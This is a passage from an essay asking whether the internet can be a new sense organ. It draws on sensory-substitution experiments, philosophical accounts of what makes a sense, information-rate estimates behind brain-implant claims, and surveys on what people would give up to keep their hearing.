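None of these writers gives much of an argument, but a defender can use their examples to make a better one. Sight is valuable because it informs people of things they aren't touching, soon enough and accurately enough to act on, without their having to work anything out. A cyclist looks up, sees a black cloud and turns for home. Another glances at the rain radar on her phone, sees a band of rain 30 kilometres to the west, and does the same. She trusts the map as readily as he trusts his eyes, and both find out about the rain before it reaches them. She can learn about traffic jams, late trains and her daughter's flight in the same way. The defender can argue that if he senses the rain, so does she.

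Being artificial doesn't rule out the phone as a sense organ, since a stick or a cochlear implant can serve a sense. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach us, so the radar picture's delay of a few minutes doesn't rule it out either. Descartes held that the movements in our nerves needn't resemble what they make us perceive, so the coloured patches on the radar map needn't look like rain.

A harder objection is that the second cyclist reads the map with her eyes, so she is using sight. The defender can reply that the blind man uses his stick with his hand, and Descartes was still tempted to call it a sixth sense. Whether this reply works depends partly on whether information that comes in through one sense can ever become more than a signal to that sense. Researchers can test this.

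### Seeing with the skin

Sensory substitution means using one sense to take in information that another usually gathers. In the early 1960s, Polish researchers built a helmet that drew images on the wearer's head with vibrations, but it was heavy and got hot. *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), by Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues, introduced the best-known device, a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, set 12 millimetres apart in a square grid. A television camera on a tripod supplied the picture, and each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright.

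*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reports the fullest early results. The study tested 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people, though not everyone did every test. Volunteers first tried to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart with the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes. After 60 tries, their scores were still close to chance. With correction, they reached 60 percent after 54 tries. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they identified every one correctly, in a second or less, by their third set of 18 tries.

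Seven people blind from birth each spent over 40 hours in the chair, learning to recognize about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take them 15 minutes to identify, but by the fifth time they often needed less than 10 seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. One volunteer, a psychologist who had taught students for years that things look bigger as they come closer, was startled to feel this happen on his back.

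The volunteers' reports of *where* they felt things matter more for the claim about senses. They described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever made the image grow. The 1969 article says that with enough experience the system seems to become "an extension of the sensory apparatus", in a passage reprinted by Active Archives.

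The device was a poor substitute for sight. Some people needed many hours before they could make out a face in a photograph. Blind volunteers judging which of four ways a chequered surface sloped were right 83 percent of the time and took 8.4 seconds, while sighted people looking at a screen were right 97 percent of the time and took 2.8 seconds. The blind volunteers were slower partly because they had to turn two wheels to move the camera. Outdoors, according to *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*, the amount of information easily overloaded the user.

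Bach-y-Rita's group later moved the display to the tongue, which is dense with touch receptors. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023) reports that this device, the BrainPort, gives vision of about 20/800, so a user must be 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight could make out at 800. The American threshold for legal blindness is 20/200. Roger Behm, who had been blind for 33 years, used the device to pick up balls and drop them into a cup, and insisted, "I visually see them".

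Bach-y-Rita notes in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that some philosophers agree with him. Others think that using such devices is more like reading. A person could memorize which pattern of buzzes goes with a telephone, then infer that one is in front of her, much as she would on reading the word. That would explain a good score on 25 familiar objects. It explains the ducking less well, because people don't usually duck when they read the word "ball". But White and colleagues mention the ducking only in passing, and don't say how many people did it or how often.

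### Feeling north

The chair gave blind people a version of a sense that others have. Peter König, a cognitive scientist at the University of Osnabrück, tried to add a sense of magnetic north, which no human is known to have. His group made a belt, later named feelSpace, with a compass and a ring of vibrating motors. The motor nearest north buzzes, so the buzz moves round the waist as the wearer turns. According to Nautilus' *What Do Blind People Actually See?* (2014), the man who wore the first belt for six weeks could point towards his home from a town 100 miles away.

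Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005), in *Beyond sensory substitution*, then tested the belt on several people, also for six weeks. They found that the signal improved performance, but only half the wearers reported that the quality of their experience had changed. One of them said he was intuitively aware of the direction of his home or office. Even with the belt off, he felt the vibration move when he turned over in bed at night.

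A larger study, *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), included a control group. Nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and trained outdoors for about an hour and a half a day, while five others did the same training without a belt. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. The wearers described being more aware of how places lay in relation to each other and to themselves, rather than feeling a magnetic field. Their dreaming sleep also lengthened on the first night of training, which fits the idea that they were learning a skill. But the belt made no statistically significant difference in a test of finding the way back to a starting point.

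With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The reports are also open to doubt, because people know whether they are wearing a buzzing belt, and the researchers had chosen volunteers who were motivated and good at describing their experience. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) reports clearer results from 27 trained wearers and 26 controls, who explored a virtual environment. The wearers learned its layout better, and its routes somewhat better. The controls had no training, so part of the wearers' advantage may have come from spending six weeks paying attention to directions.

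Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, reports that nine belt wearers trained for up to 15 months and made significant gains in navigation. This doesn't match the 2016 study, which also had nine wearers, so the review's summary needs some caution. The review also describes rats that learned to detect infrared light after researchers converted it into electrical stimulation of the part of the brain that handles touch, and the rats kept their sense of touch.

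Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?*, propose looking for automatic responses to test whether someone wearing a device that signals north perceives north or only works it out. People can't help hearing where a sound comes from, but they have to interpret a compass. So if a trained user can ignore the north signal at will, she isn't perceiving north. Being unable to ignore it doesn't prove that she perceives north, however, because skilled readers can't help reading, and reading isn't a sense.

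Researchers built a device that turns the direction of the wearer's head into a sound like wind in the ears, a cue that sailors use. People found it easy to use, but after five days of training their responses were not automatic enough to suggest perception. Five days is short compared with the belt wearers' seven weeks. In an earlier laboratory study, two of the same researchers used a similar sound to train people seated on a motorised chair in a dark room, and the sound did interfere with their sense of how they were turning.

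### Signals that arrive over the internet

In all these experiments the sensor is on or near the person, but for the internet to be a sense, the signal must be able to come from anywhere.

Neuroscientist David Eagleman and Scott Novich built a vest for deaf people that turns sound into vibrations on the torso. Matching the inner ear would take several thousand motors, more than fit on a body, but a few are enough once a computer has compressed the speech. A later wristband uses four, each for a different range of frequencies. In one test, wearers felt one of 14 everyday sounds, such as a doorbell, and tried to pick it from three options. They improved with practice. After six months, one user said, "I perceive the sound in my head". Eagleman and Perrotta concede that nobody can verify this, and they have an interest in the outcome because their company sells the wristband.

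Eagleman has also tried the vest with live online data. In a 2015 TED talk he described a volunteer who feels a pattern for five seconds, presses one of two buttons, and learns a second later whether he chose well. The volunteer doesn't know that the patterns come from the stock market or that the buttons mean "buy" and "sell". Eagleman wanted to see whether people would improve, but he gave no results in the talk. Success would show that people can learn a useful rule from vibrations, but it would not by itself show that they feel the market as the man in the chair felt a telephone in front of him.

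Moon Ribas's earthquake implant comes closer to Koh's idea. According to How We Get To Next's *Sense Hacking*, it uses data from monitoring services around the world and responds to any earthquake above 1.0 on the Richter scale, shaking harder for larger ones. Ribas says it has made her realise how alive the planet is. Her collaborator Neil Harbisson has fed video from space agencies into his antenna, though he can manage only a few hours a day before he gets a headache. Both artists are describing their own work, and the article reports no tests of what they can detect.

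The most ambitious experiment was Kevin Warwick's. In 2002, surgeons in Oxford put an array of 100 tiny electrodes into a nerve in his left arm, where it stayed for about three months. From New York, he used the signals in that nerve to open and close a robot hand in Reading, England. Sensors in the robot's fingertips sent back signals that stimulated the same nerve, so he could feel how firmly the hand was gripping. This was Wiener's artificial hand, connected to the arm by the internet. Warwick was both the lead scientist and the only subject, but the experiment shows that a person can feel pressure on an object thousands of kilometres away.

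It is less clear that the internet was the sense organ. The fingertip sensors detected the pressure, and the network carried the signal to his arm as a nerve would. One could call the whole chain an organ, since the eye is little use without the optic nerve. But then the internet is part of a sense only when it links the right kind of sensor to a person through the right kind of connection.

### What the devices have in common

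The devices that worked best all had a live signal. The output of the camera and the compass changed as the world around them did.

These devices also had a fixed mapping, so the same thing always produced the same stimulus. In a version of the tongue display for people who have lost their sense of balance, the tingling is in the middle of the tongue when the head is upright and moves towards the tip when the head tips forward. Users can learn this with practice because it never changes.

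The signal also changed as the wearers moved. When they swept the camera, the picture slid across their backs, and when they turned round, the buzz moved round the belt. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a stimulus to a stable object in the world when changes in the signal exactly match their own movements, and otherwise feel it as something happening to them. That fits the difference between the fixed and the moving camera. But not every judgment requires movement. Experienced blind users could tell vertical bars from horizontal ones almost perfectly while hardly moving the camera.

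Ribas's implant has a live signal and a fixed mapping, but nothing she does changes the signal. If White and colleagues are right, she should feel her arm shaking and infer an earthquake. That would make her more like the officer reading the depth sounder than the man with the stick. Warwick's implant had all three features, because the pressure signal rose as he closed the hand.

On an ordinary phone's walking map, too, the dot moves as the owner walks and the arrow turns as she turns, by a rule that stays the same from day to day. Someone who crosses an unfamiliar city by glancing at the map as she would glance at the street is probably the best everyday example for the claim that the internet is a sense organ. A web search is a much worse example, because the same words can bring up different pages tomorrow, and she can't see another side of the results by moving around them, as she could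 with an object.

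## Whether the internet meets the conditions for being a sense

We need some idea of what a sense is to call the walking map a better candidate than the web search. *The Individuation of the Senses*, a survey of the philosophical work, separates the question of what kind of faculty counts as a sense from the question of what distinguishes one sense from another. To be a new sense, the internet has to be a sense and also differ from sight, hearing and the rest.

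### Grice, Keeley and Macpherson

Much of the discussion starts from an article that the British philosopher Paul Grice published in 1962. He listed four things that might tell the senses apart:

- What the sense makes us aware of, such as colour for sight and loudness for hearing.
- What the experience is like for the person having it.
- The physical stimulus, such as light, or pressure waves in air.
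- The sense organ and how it connects to the brain.

Grice imagined Martians with two pairs of eyes, who insist that looking with the upper pair feels quite different from looking with the lower. According to Gray (2012), Grice suggested that a new kind of experience might be enough to make a new sense, an idea that later philosophers found more controversial than the list. Koh's proposed internet sense would pass that test if being online involved an experience unlike seeing, hearing or touching, but he doesn't describe one.

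Brian Keeley, an American philosopher, wanted a definition of a sense that also works for animals, which can't tell us what their experience is like. In his 2002 definition, quoted in *What counts as touch*, an animal has a sense if it has a suitably wired organ "historically dedicated" to guiding its behaviour in response to some identifiable kind of physical energy. The four conditions concern the stimulus, the nerves, the behaviour and the dedication. The dedication condition excludes abilities that an organ has by accident. You can tell a charged battery from a flat one by licking it, but your tongue didn't evolve for that, so you have no electric sense. Some fish do have one, because they have organs for detecting electric fields and use them to navigate and find other animals.

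In *Taxonomising the Senses* (2011), the philosopher Fiona Macpherson argues that it is a mistake to choose between the criteria. In her example, a bat works out the size, shape and position of what is in front of it by calling and listening for the echo. The stimulus is a pressure wave and the organ is an ear, so by those criteria the bat is hearing. But it learns about solid objects at a distance, as in sight. Pit vipers are similarly hard to classify. They detect infrared through pits below their eyes, accurately enough for a blind rattlesnake to strike at vulnerable parts of its prey, and the signals from the pits and eyes partly overlap in the brain.

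Macpherson concludes that senses differ by degrees. She treats Grice's criteria as the dimensions of a space in which every actual and possible sense has a position. A bat's sonar lies somewhere between human sight and hearing, so we don't have to classify it as either.

She also argues that nothing in the ordinary idea of a sense limits us to five. People readily accept balance and the awareness of where one's limbs are as senses, and they can follow films about characters with X-ray vision. So the internet's absence from the traditional list doesn't rule it out. But her space is better for comparing senses than for deciding what counts as one, since a library also has a position on some of its dimensions.

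Grice's and Keeley's lists both include the stimulus and the organ, so together they provide six conditions to apply to things people do online.

| Condition | Live webcam | Remote-controlled robot | Traffic map | News feed | Search engine or chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user becomes aware of (Grice) | Colours, shapes and movement in a distant place | The same, and how things there respond to a push | How fast cars are moving on each road | Anything people post about | Anything people have written about, or a program's answer |
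| What the experience is like (Grice) | Watching a film | Watching a film that responds, perhaps with touch | Reading a map | Reading, with some watching | Reading or chatting |
| Physical stimulus (Grice, Keeley) | Light at the camera, then light at the eye | Light, sometimes pressure | Signals from drivers' phones, then light at the eye | No particular kind at the source | No particular kind at the source |
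| Organ and nerves (Grice, Keeley) | The eye's | The eye's, sometimes the skin's | The eye's | The eye's or ear's | The eye's or ear's |
| Behaviour it guides (Keeley) | Deciding whether the surf is worth the drive | Acting on things in the distant place | Avoiding a jam | Talking, planning, voting | Almost anything |
| Organ dedicated to this use (Keeley) | No | No | No | No | No |

Keeley's definition excludes all five, because people use them through ordinary eyes, ears and skin. It would also exclude the belt that signals north, since the human waist has no history of detecting magnetism. A cochlear implant comes closer to qualifying, because it stimulates a nerve that has always served hearing. Anyone who thinks an artificial sense is possible will find this definition too strict, unless a person's own upbringing can count as the relevant history, in which case someone who had worn the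 belt since infancy might qualify.

By Macpherson's method, seeing through a webcam is very close to ordinary sight. This supports the claim that people can see over the internet but counts against the claim that they do so with a new sense. The traffic map is the only case that provides information no natural sense can, namely the speed of cars across a whole city, but using it feels like reading a map.

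The news feed and the search engine have the opposite difficulty, because they cover too much to be senses. You can't see that a couple has divorced or that a king died in 1286, except by reading the words. Aristotle thought that each sense has a restricted range of things only it can detect, and even philosophers who reject his list accept that senses are selective. A search engine gives access to prices, gossip, proofs and the distant past, a range that language has but no sense does.

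### Seeing for yourself and being told

Someone who reads that a bridge has closed relies on another person having found out and reported it honestly. Philosophers call this kind of information *testimony*, and it makes up most of what people get from the internet. The reader may or may not believe the report, but doesn't perceive the bridge. If the internet is a sense organ because it informs people about distant events, then so are newspapers and neighbours who pass on news.

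This is a good objection to the news feed, but it doesn't obviously apply to a webcam, because people can operate one without believing anything. In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that when we look at a photograph of a dead relative, we literally see the relative. He pointed out that we see things in mirrors and through telescopes, and he found no good reason to deny that we also see things through photographs and television.

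Walton compares an explorer who returns from the jungle with sketches of a dinosaur to one who returns with photographs. The sketches show what the explorer thought was there. If he had hallucinated the dinosaur, he would still have drawn it, but a camera would have recorded an empty clearing. So one condition for seeing through a picture is that the picture depends on the scene but not on anyone's beliefs about it.

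That condition isn't enough. Walton imagines a machine that responds to light but prints a description instead of a picture. Nobody's beliefs affect the output, yet a person reading it wouldn't be seeing the scene. He thinks the difference is in the mistakes we are liable to make. When we see things, the ones we find hard to tell apart really are alike, so someone looking at a distant building may take a house for a barn. Someone reading a description may take "house" for "horse" because the words look alike, even though houses and horses don't.

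Software now does what Walton's machine did. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister suggest having a computer narrate a scene aloud to blind people, so that they learn which people and objects are present and where. That may well be more useful than a grid of vibrators on the back, but by Walton's test the person with the narrator is being told about the room, while the person in the vibrating chair has some claim to perceive it.

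The traffic map only partly passes the test. Software sets the colours by averaging signals from phones, without anyone forming a belief about the road. The mistakes are mostly the right kind, because a driver who confuses orange with red confuses slow traffic with slower traffic, and one who looks at the wrong line probably picks a nearby road. But a driver who can't tell red from green may confuse a standstill with an open road, which nobody looking at the road itself would do.

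In a 2004 article on why photographs are good evidence, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin reply to Walton that seeing something also requires information about where it is relative to you. If you walk to the left while looking at a tree, the tree shifts to the right in your view. A photograph of the tree carries plenty of information about its colour and shape, but the picture stays the same even if you take it to another country. Cohen and Meskin conclude that we don't see things through photographs. They think photographs are valuable as evidence partly because they show what something looks like without showing where it is relative to the viewer.

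A live webcam fails their test as clearly as a printed photograph does. If you watch a harbour in Lima from your desk, turning your chair or moving to Norway doesn't change where the boats appear on the screen. Even if you know where Lima is, you didn't learn it from the picture.

Walton answers that if enough mirrors surround a flower, you may have no idea where it is, but you surely see it. Cohen and Meskin reply that the light still carries information about the flower's location, even if you can't work it out. That reply saves their condition, but makes it harder to see why the information matters if the viewer can't use it. I expect most people would say they saw the boats, and would agree that they didn't see where the boats were.

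Location matters to the claim about sense organs, whichever of them is right about the word "see". The volunteers in the vibrating chair perceived objects as being in front of them only when they controlled the camera, and the blind man can tell where the stone is by using his stick. A webcam on a wall in Lima doesn't give its viewers this sense of where things are in relation to them, but a robot they controlled might.

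### The robot in the garden

In 1995 the artist and engineer Ken Goldberg and his colleagues built the Telegarden, a small garden with a robot arm in the middle, connected to the web. People anywhere could move the arm, look at the plants through its camera, water them and sow seeds. The Telegarden later moved to a museum in Linz, Austria, and ran until 2004. Some visitors asked how they could be sure the garden was real, since a collection of stored pictures might have looked the same. Goldberg named the study of such questions *telepistemology*, the theory of knowledge at a distance, and edited a book about it, *The Robot in the Garden*.

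Another of his installations made the doubt harder to ignore. Visitors could have a robot burn or puncture what the site said were genuine hundred-dollar bills, after a warning that defacing currency was a crime. When asked afterwards whether the bills and the experiment were real, almost all said no.

Alvin Goldman, who wrote a chapter in the book, is the best-known defender of *reliabilism*. On this view, a person knows something if her belief is true and comes from a reliable process, even if she can't prove the process is reliable. So if an honest site shows a Telegarden visitor a marigold by the robot and she believes it is there, she can know it is there even though she couldn't detect a clever fake. But her knowledge also depends on her surroundings. In a case Goldman made famous, a man driving through a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them happens to look at the one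 real barn, and most philosophers say he doesn't know it's a barn. The same would be true of the visitor if most garden robots online were fakes. Convincing artificial video has made such fakes a practical worry for webcams too.

This account persuasively explains how people can *know* things through a remote robot, but it gives less support to the claim that they perceive those things. Reliable testimony also gives knowledge, so someone who phoned the museum and asked about the marigold might know about it just as well.

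The robot adds control. The visitor could water a patch of soil and see whether it darkened, or move the camera to look behind a leaf. People can do such things with their eyes and hands, but not with a report. The Telegarden's control was slow and jerky because its pictures were stills that arrived after a delay. Warwick had much better control of his robot hand, which sent pressure signals into a nerve. A faked garden could also respond to clicks, so control doesn't prove that the garden is real. But in an honest installation, the remote robot meets Walton's conditions and much of what Cohen and Meskin ask for. An important difference is that the visitor learns where the leaf is relative to the robot, not relative to her own body.

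### How much the eye takes in

The cyclist with the rain radar still had to read it with her eyes, and people take in everything else from the internet through sight, hearing or touch. On this objection, the internet lets the existing senses reach more things but doesn't add a new sense.

The information a sense carries can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate that one light-detecting cone cell in the eye can send about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in an eye can send about 1.6 billion. Cells in the retina compress this information before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and can carry perhaps 100 million bits a second at most. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, report a lower estimate of about 10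 million, and *The restless brain* gives a figure of one million.

Even the highest of these is less than a home internet connection can deliver. According to The New York Times (2024), a typical American home downloads about 262 million bits a second, and streaming a high-definition video takes about 5 million. The connection can carry several times as much data as the optic nerve, so a faster one wouldn't let anybody take in more of the world.

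Language is far slower. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that people speak all of them at about 39 bits a second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. When each syllable carries 5 bits, the listener is in effect choosing among 32 possible syllables, and at 8 bits the choice is among 256. Speakers produce nearly 8 syllables a second in the first kind of language and about 5 in the second, so the information rates are nearly the same.

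People's deliberate actions convey information even more slowly than that. Zheng and Meister estimate that a skilled typist, typing two words a second, produces about 10 bits a second, because words average five letters and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded looks at the cube for about 5.5 seconds first. In that time he takes in one of about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, which is 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. A top Tetris player manages about 7 bits a second.

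Part of the gap between the figures for speech and typing comes from how they were calculated. Coupé's team measured how hard each syllable is to predict from only the one before it, while the estimate of one bit a letter assumes a reader who predicts from all the preceding text. At one bit a letter, someone talking at 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second.

On the highest estimate, the optic nerve could carry as many bits in one second as a person would get from 29 days of nonstop reading. This assumes that reading provides 40 bits a second, which is within Zheng and Meister's range of 28 to 45. Almost none of what reaches the eye affects what a person does. When a person in Lima looks up from the street to watch the harbour, the total amount of information reaching her eyes hardly changes. She has exchanged one scene for another, and she may miss a bus while she watches the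 boats. A true extra sense usually works alongside the others, as when a person reading a book smells smoke. A phone that buzzes when the front door opens comes closer to this than a screen does, though it conveys almost no information.

A new sense doesn't require a new organ, since the bat's sonar uses its ears. Nor does it require a high rate of information. By one estimate that Xie and Alanwar cite, taste carries about a thousand bits a second and sight about ten million, yet taste still counts as a sense. But the bat's ears and brain are built for sonar, and it can use echoes without stopping what it is doing. Most uses of the internet rely on no such specialized biology and require us to stop and look at a screen, so the objection succeeds against the claim that the internet as a whole is an additional sense.

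The weaker claim that some things online extend the senses people already have is still defensible. The best cases are the remote robot and the walking map, because each changes in a regular way as the user acts. The robot is the better case of seeing or touching something far away, but the map is better at informing a person about her own surroundings. It also meets Cohen and Meskin's requirement by showing where the next street is relative to her. A fixed webcam is the next-best case. The traffic map is more like a thermometer, because its user reads it as an instrument, in what Ihde called a hermeneutic relation.

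In a news feed, live video of a flooded street may extend sight, while the caption beneath it is testimony. The feed as a whole resembles a conversation in which other people and software choose the subject. A search engine is more like a library with a very fast librarian. A chatbot is more like a conversation, because it composes its answer for the person asking. If someone asks a chatbot whether her front door is locked and it checks a live sensor, it passes on a reading, much as a friend at the house might.

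### Musk's slow cyborg

Elon Musk has drawn wide attention to the rate at which information passes between people and machines, which he thinks is too slow. Live Science's *Elon Musk Sees Brain-Computer Systems in Humans' Future* reports that he told a technology conference in June 2016, "We're already a cyborg," because people's emails and social media are a partial version of them and their phones give them superpowers. He later told Axios that phones, computers and watches already form a "tertiary layer" on people's thinking. In 2024 he said that people communicate at a few bits a second and AI at trillions, so AI would get bored, and talking to people would be "like talking to a tree", according to Fortune (2024). He hopes the brain implants made by his company Neuralink will provide a faster connection.

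He is right about the few bits a second. A typist at 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits a second, so someone typing 40 words a minute on a phone produces about 3. Dictating at 160 words a minute raises that to 13, without surgery. If people can't deliberately produce much more than this by any route, an implant would be three or four times faster than their thumbs but no faster than their voices. Someone dictating to a machine that ran at a trillion bits a second would still be nearly 80 billion times slower than the machine.

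Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Neuralink "the Musk illusion". People feel that their minds hold far more than they can say. Zheng and Meister think this is because people could have any of a great many thoughts in the next second, though they will have only one. The two researchers predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

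That is a prediction, and all the measurements behind it come from people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts most of the argument but notes that it leaves open whether people have a faster stream of thought that hands and voices can't express.

Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, whose objection Xie and Alanwar report, argue that the limit of 10 bits a second applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. The implant company Paradromics calculates that describing someone's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, if each of 14 groups of joints can be in 10 positions and is sampled 10 times a second. This figure is too high because it treats every position as equally likely, when a person halfway through a step is almost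 certain to finish it. Paradromics also stands to profit from selling implants. But Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point is sound. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist hits the keys because it doesn't affect the text, but force is essential when someone guides a robot's hand round an egg. So a fast implant might help much more with controlling a remote robot than with talking to AI.

Brain implants have so far conveyed information more slowly than ordinary speech. One that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute in 2021, which Zheng and Meister put at 1.5 bits a second. A speech implant reached 62 words a minute in 2023, or about 5 bits a second, but got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, communicated through an implant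 at about 32 words a minute with more than 97 percent of the words right. Neuralink said its first patient could select targets with a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse.

These are remarkable results for people who had lost their speech or the use of their hands. They don't show that a limit exists, because early devices would be slow whether or not there is one. Evidence against the limit would be an implant user who chose words or targets much faster than any healthy person can. Musk forecast in 2024 that within a year or two a Neuralink user would beat professional video gamers, but his reason was faster reactions, which would mean a shorter delay rather than more information.

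Jiang gives another reason why adding electrodes may not speed people up much. However fast the device reads, the person still has to decide which words to communicate, because her brain also contains words she is only considering, rejecting or reading. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford found that implants could pick up imagined speech, including numbers that people were silently counting. They tried a safeguard in which the decoder started only when the user imagined saying a password, "chitty chitty bang bang".

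The 10-bit limit doesn't apply in the same way to signals going into the brain, where the standard is the eye's millions of bits. Zheng and Meister wrote that retinal implants had failed, since all the patients remained legally blind. A trial that Frank Holz and colleagues published in October 2025 makes that look premature. They implanted a two-millimetre-wide chip under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision, and gave them glasses that project a camera's picture onto the chip in infrared. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart.

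The glasses film whatever the patient is facing, but the chip would respond in the same way to pictures from the harbour in Lima. She would then receive a distant scene through cells that have always served sight, with no screen in front of her. Cohen and Meskin would still deny that she saw the boats, because their position in her view wouldn't change when she turned her head.

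## Giving up hearing or giving up a century of technology

Another way to argue that technology has become like a sense is to ask people whether they would sooner give up their hearing or all the technology of the last hundred years. Someone who chooses deafness, or even hesitates, seems to admit that technology is as much a part of her as her hearing.

Giving up a century of technology would leave you with more than you might expect, because a lot of what feels modern is over a hundred years old. Gordon (2012) reports in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* that running water and indoor plumbing came to American cities between 1890 and 1930, and that 93 percent of Iowa farmers owned a car by 1926. The country's first commercial airline flight took off that April, carrying 98 pounds of mail at 90 miles an hour. You would keep electric light, cars, the telephone, the radio and, in a city, probably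 a flushing toilet. You would lose antibiotics, the polio and measles vaccines, television, jets, computers and the internet. Films would be silent again, because *The Jazz Singer* came out in 1927.

### Two arguments from one choice

One conclusion people might draw is that technology is as much a part of us as a sense is. Written out in full, this *parts argument* has four premises:

1. Some people would rather lose their hearing than the technology of the last hundred years.
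2. So that technology matters to them at least as much as their hearing.
3. Their hearing is part of them.
4. Anything that matters to a person as much as a part of her does is also part of her.
5. Therefore the technology is part of them, as much as a sense is.

The other conclusion is that technology has already changed us more than a new implant would, so implants are nothing special. This *change argument* starts from the same place:

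1. Some people would rather lose their hearing than the technology of the last hundred years.
2. So losing the technology would change them more than losing a sense.
3. Gaining something changes a person as much as losing it would.
4. So gaining the technology changed people more than gaining a whole sense would.
5. A new implant would give a person one new sense at most.
6. Therefore technology has already changed people more than a new implant would.

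### What people say they would give up

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample to choose between hearing and a century of technology, but psychologists have asked about smaller trade-offs. Herz and Bajec (2022), in *Your Money or Your Sense of Smell?*, surveyed 407 people, nearly half of them students at two American universities, with questions like "would you rather lose your hearing or your phone?" The table gives the percentage who would lose each sense to keep each item.

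| To keep | Would lose hearing | Would lose sight | Would lose smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pet | 20.1 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| Their hair | 9.6 | 2.5 | 37.9 |
| Their phone | 3.2 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| $10,000 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 20.2 |
| Their little left toe | 2.3 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| A dream vacation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Online shopping | 1.7 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Favourite social media | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Favourite streaming service | 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 |

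Phones rank low in these comparisons, well below hair. In *Losing Your Sense of Smell*, Becht, Dijksterhuis and Kamalski (2025) repeated part of the survey with 200 Dutch students and recent graduates. To keep a phone, 20 percent would have given up their sense of smell, but only 1 percent their hearing.

Gizmodo's *Would You Give Up Your Sense of Smell Before You Gave Up* reports a much higher figure from a 2011 survey of 7,000 people aged 16 to 30, in which 53 percent chose technology over smell. The wording may explain the gap, since a person who lost a phone could still use a laptop, while "tech" could mean everything with a screen. A century of technology includes far more than that, so the low figures for phones don't show that people would give it up to keep their hearing.

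In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked Americans whether they would give up one type of online service for a year in exchange for a hypothetical payment. They varied the amount across nearly 65,000 responses and estimated the payment that half of people would accept. In 2017 this was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for maps, but only $322 for all social media. The researchers suggest that people value search and email so highly partly because they need them for work. Someone whose job required driving would also want a lot of money to go a year without a car.

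The best evidence of how much people value hearing is measured in years of life. In *Evaluating Whether Sight is the Most Valued Sense*, Enoch, McDonald and colleagues (2019) had 250 British adults choose between ten years without hearing and a shorter time in perfect health. On average, they valued ten years of deafness the same as 6.8 years of perfect health, and ten years of blindness the same as 4.6. Six percent would rather have died immediately than lived ten years deaf.

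Gordon gave his audiences a choice like the one about hearing. Under option A, you keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but nothing invented since. Under option B, you get everything up to Facebook and the iPad, but you have to carry water into the house and walk to an outhouse at three in the morning in the rain. He reports that audiences usually laugh because A is so obviously better. He concludes that indoor plumbing was a more important invention than the gadgets of the previous decade, but he doesn't suggest that plumbing has become part of us.

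### How far to trust the answers

Most of these answers were hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested real choices by offering American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to leave the site for a month. They told people that they would carry out the choices of one respondent in 200, and pay only after verifying that the person had stayed away. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The 2017 figure comes to $453 over a year, more than the $322 that people in the hypothetical version wanted for giving up every social network. European students in a laboratory wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, while Americans in the hypothetical version wanted $155 to give up all messaging for a year. The groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but hypothetical prices evidently aren't always too high. Rankings are more dependable. When people picked the best and worst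 options from lists of possible losses, the resulting values had a correlation of 0.91 with the hypothetical prices.

When people are asked about a disability, they tend to focus on the impairment and forget that they would adapt and that everything else in their lives would stay the same. Health researchers call this the *focusing effect*, and the questionnaire described in *Vision and Quality of Life* uses pictures and verbal reminders to reduce it. Consistent with this effect, people in the British survey with a family history of sensory impairment would give up 1.9 of the ten years to avoid deafness, while everyone else would give up 3.4. However, only 37 people had such a history, and only one of the 250 reported being deaf.

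Experience can also make a sense seem more important. In interviews for *Older People's Experiences of Living with, Responding to and Managing Sensory Loss*, eight people called eyesight the most important sense. The other five chose the sense that had most affected their quality of life, mainly hearing.

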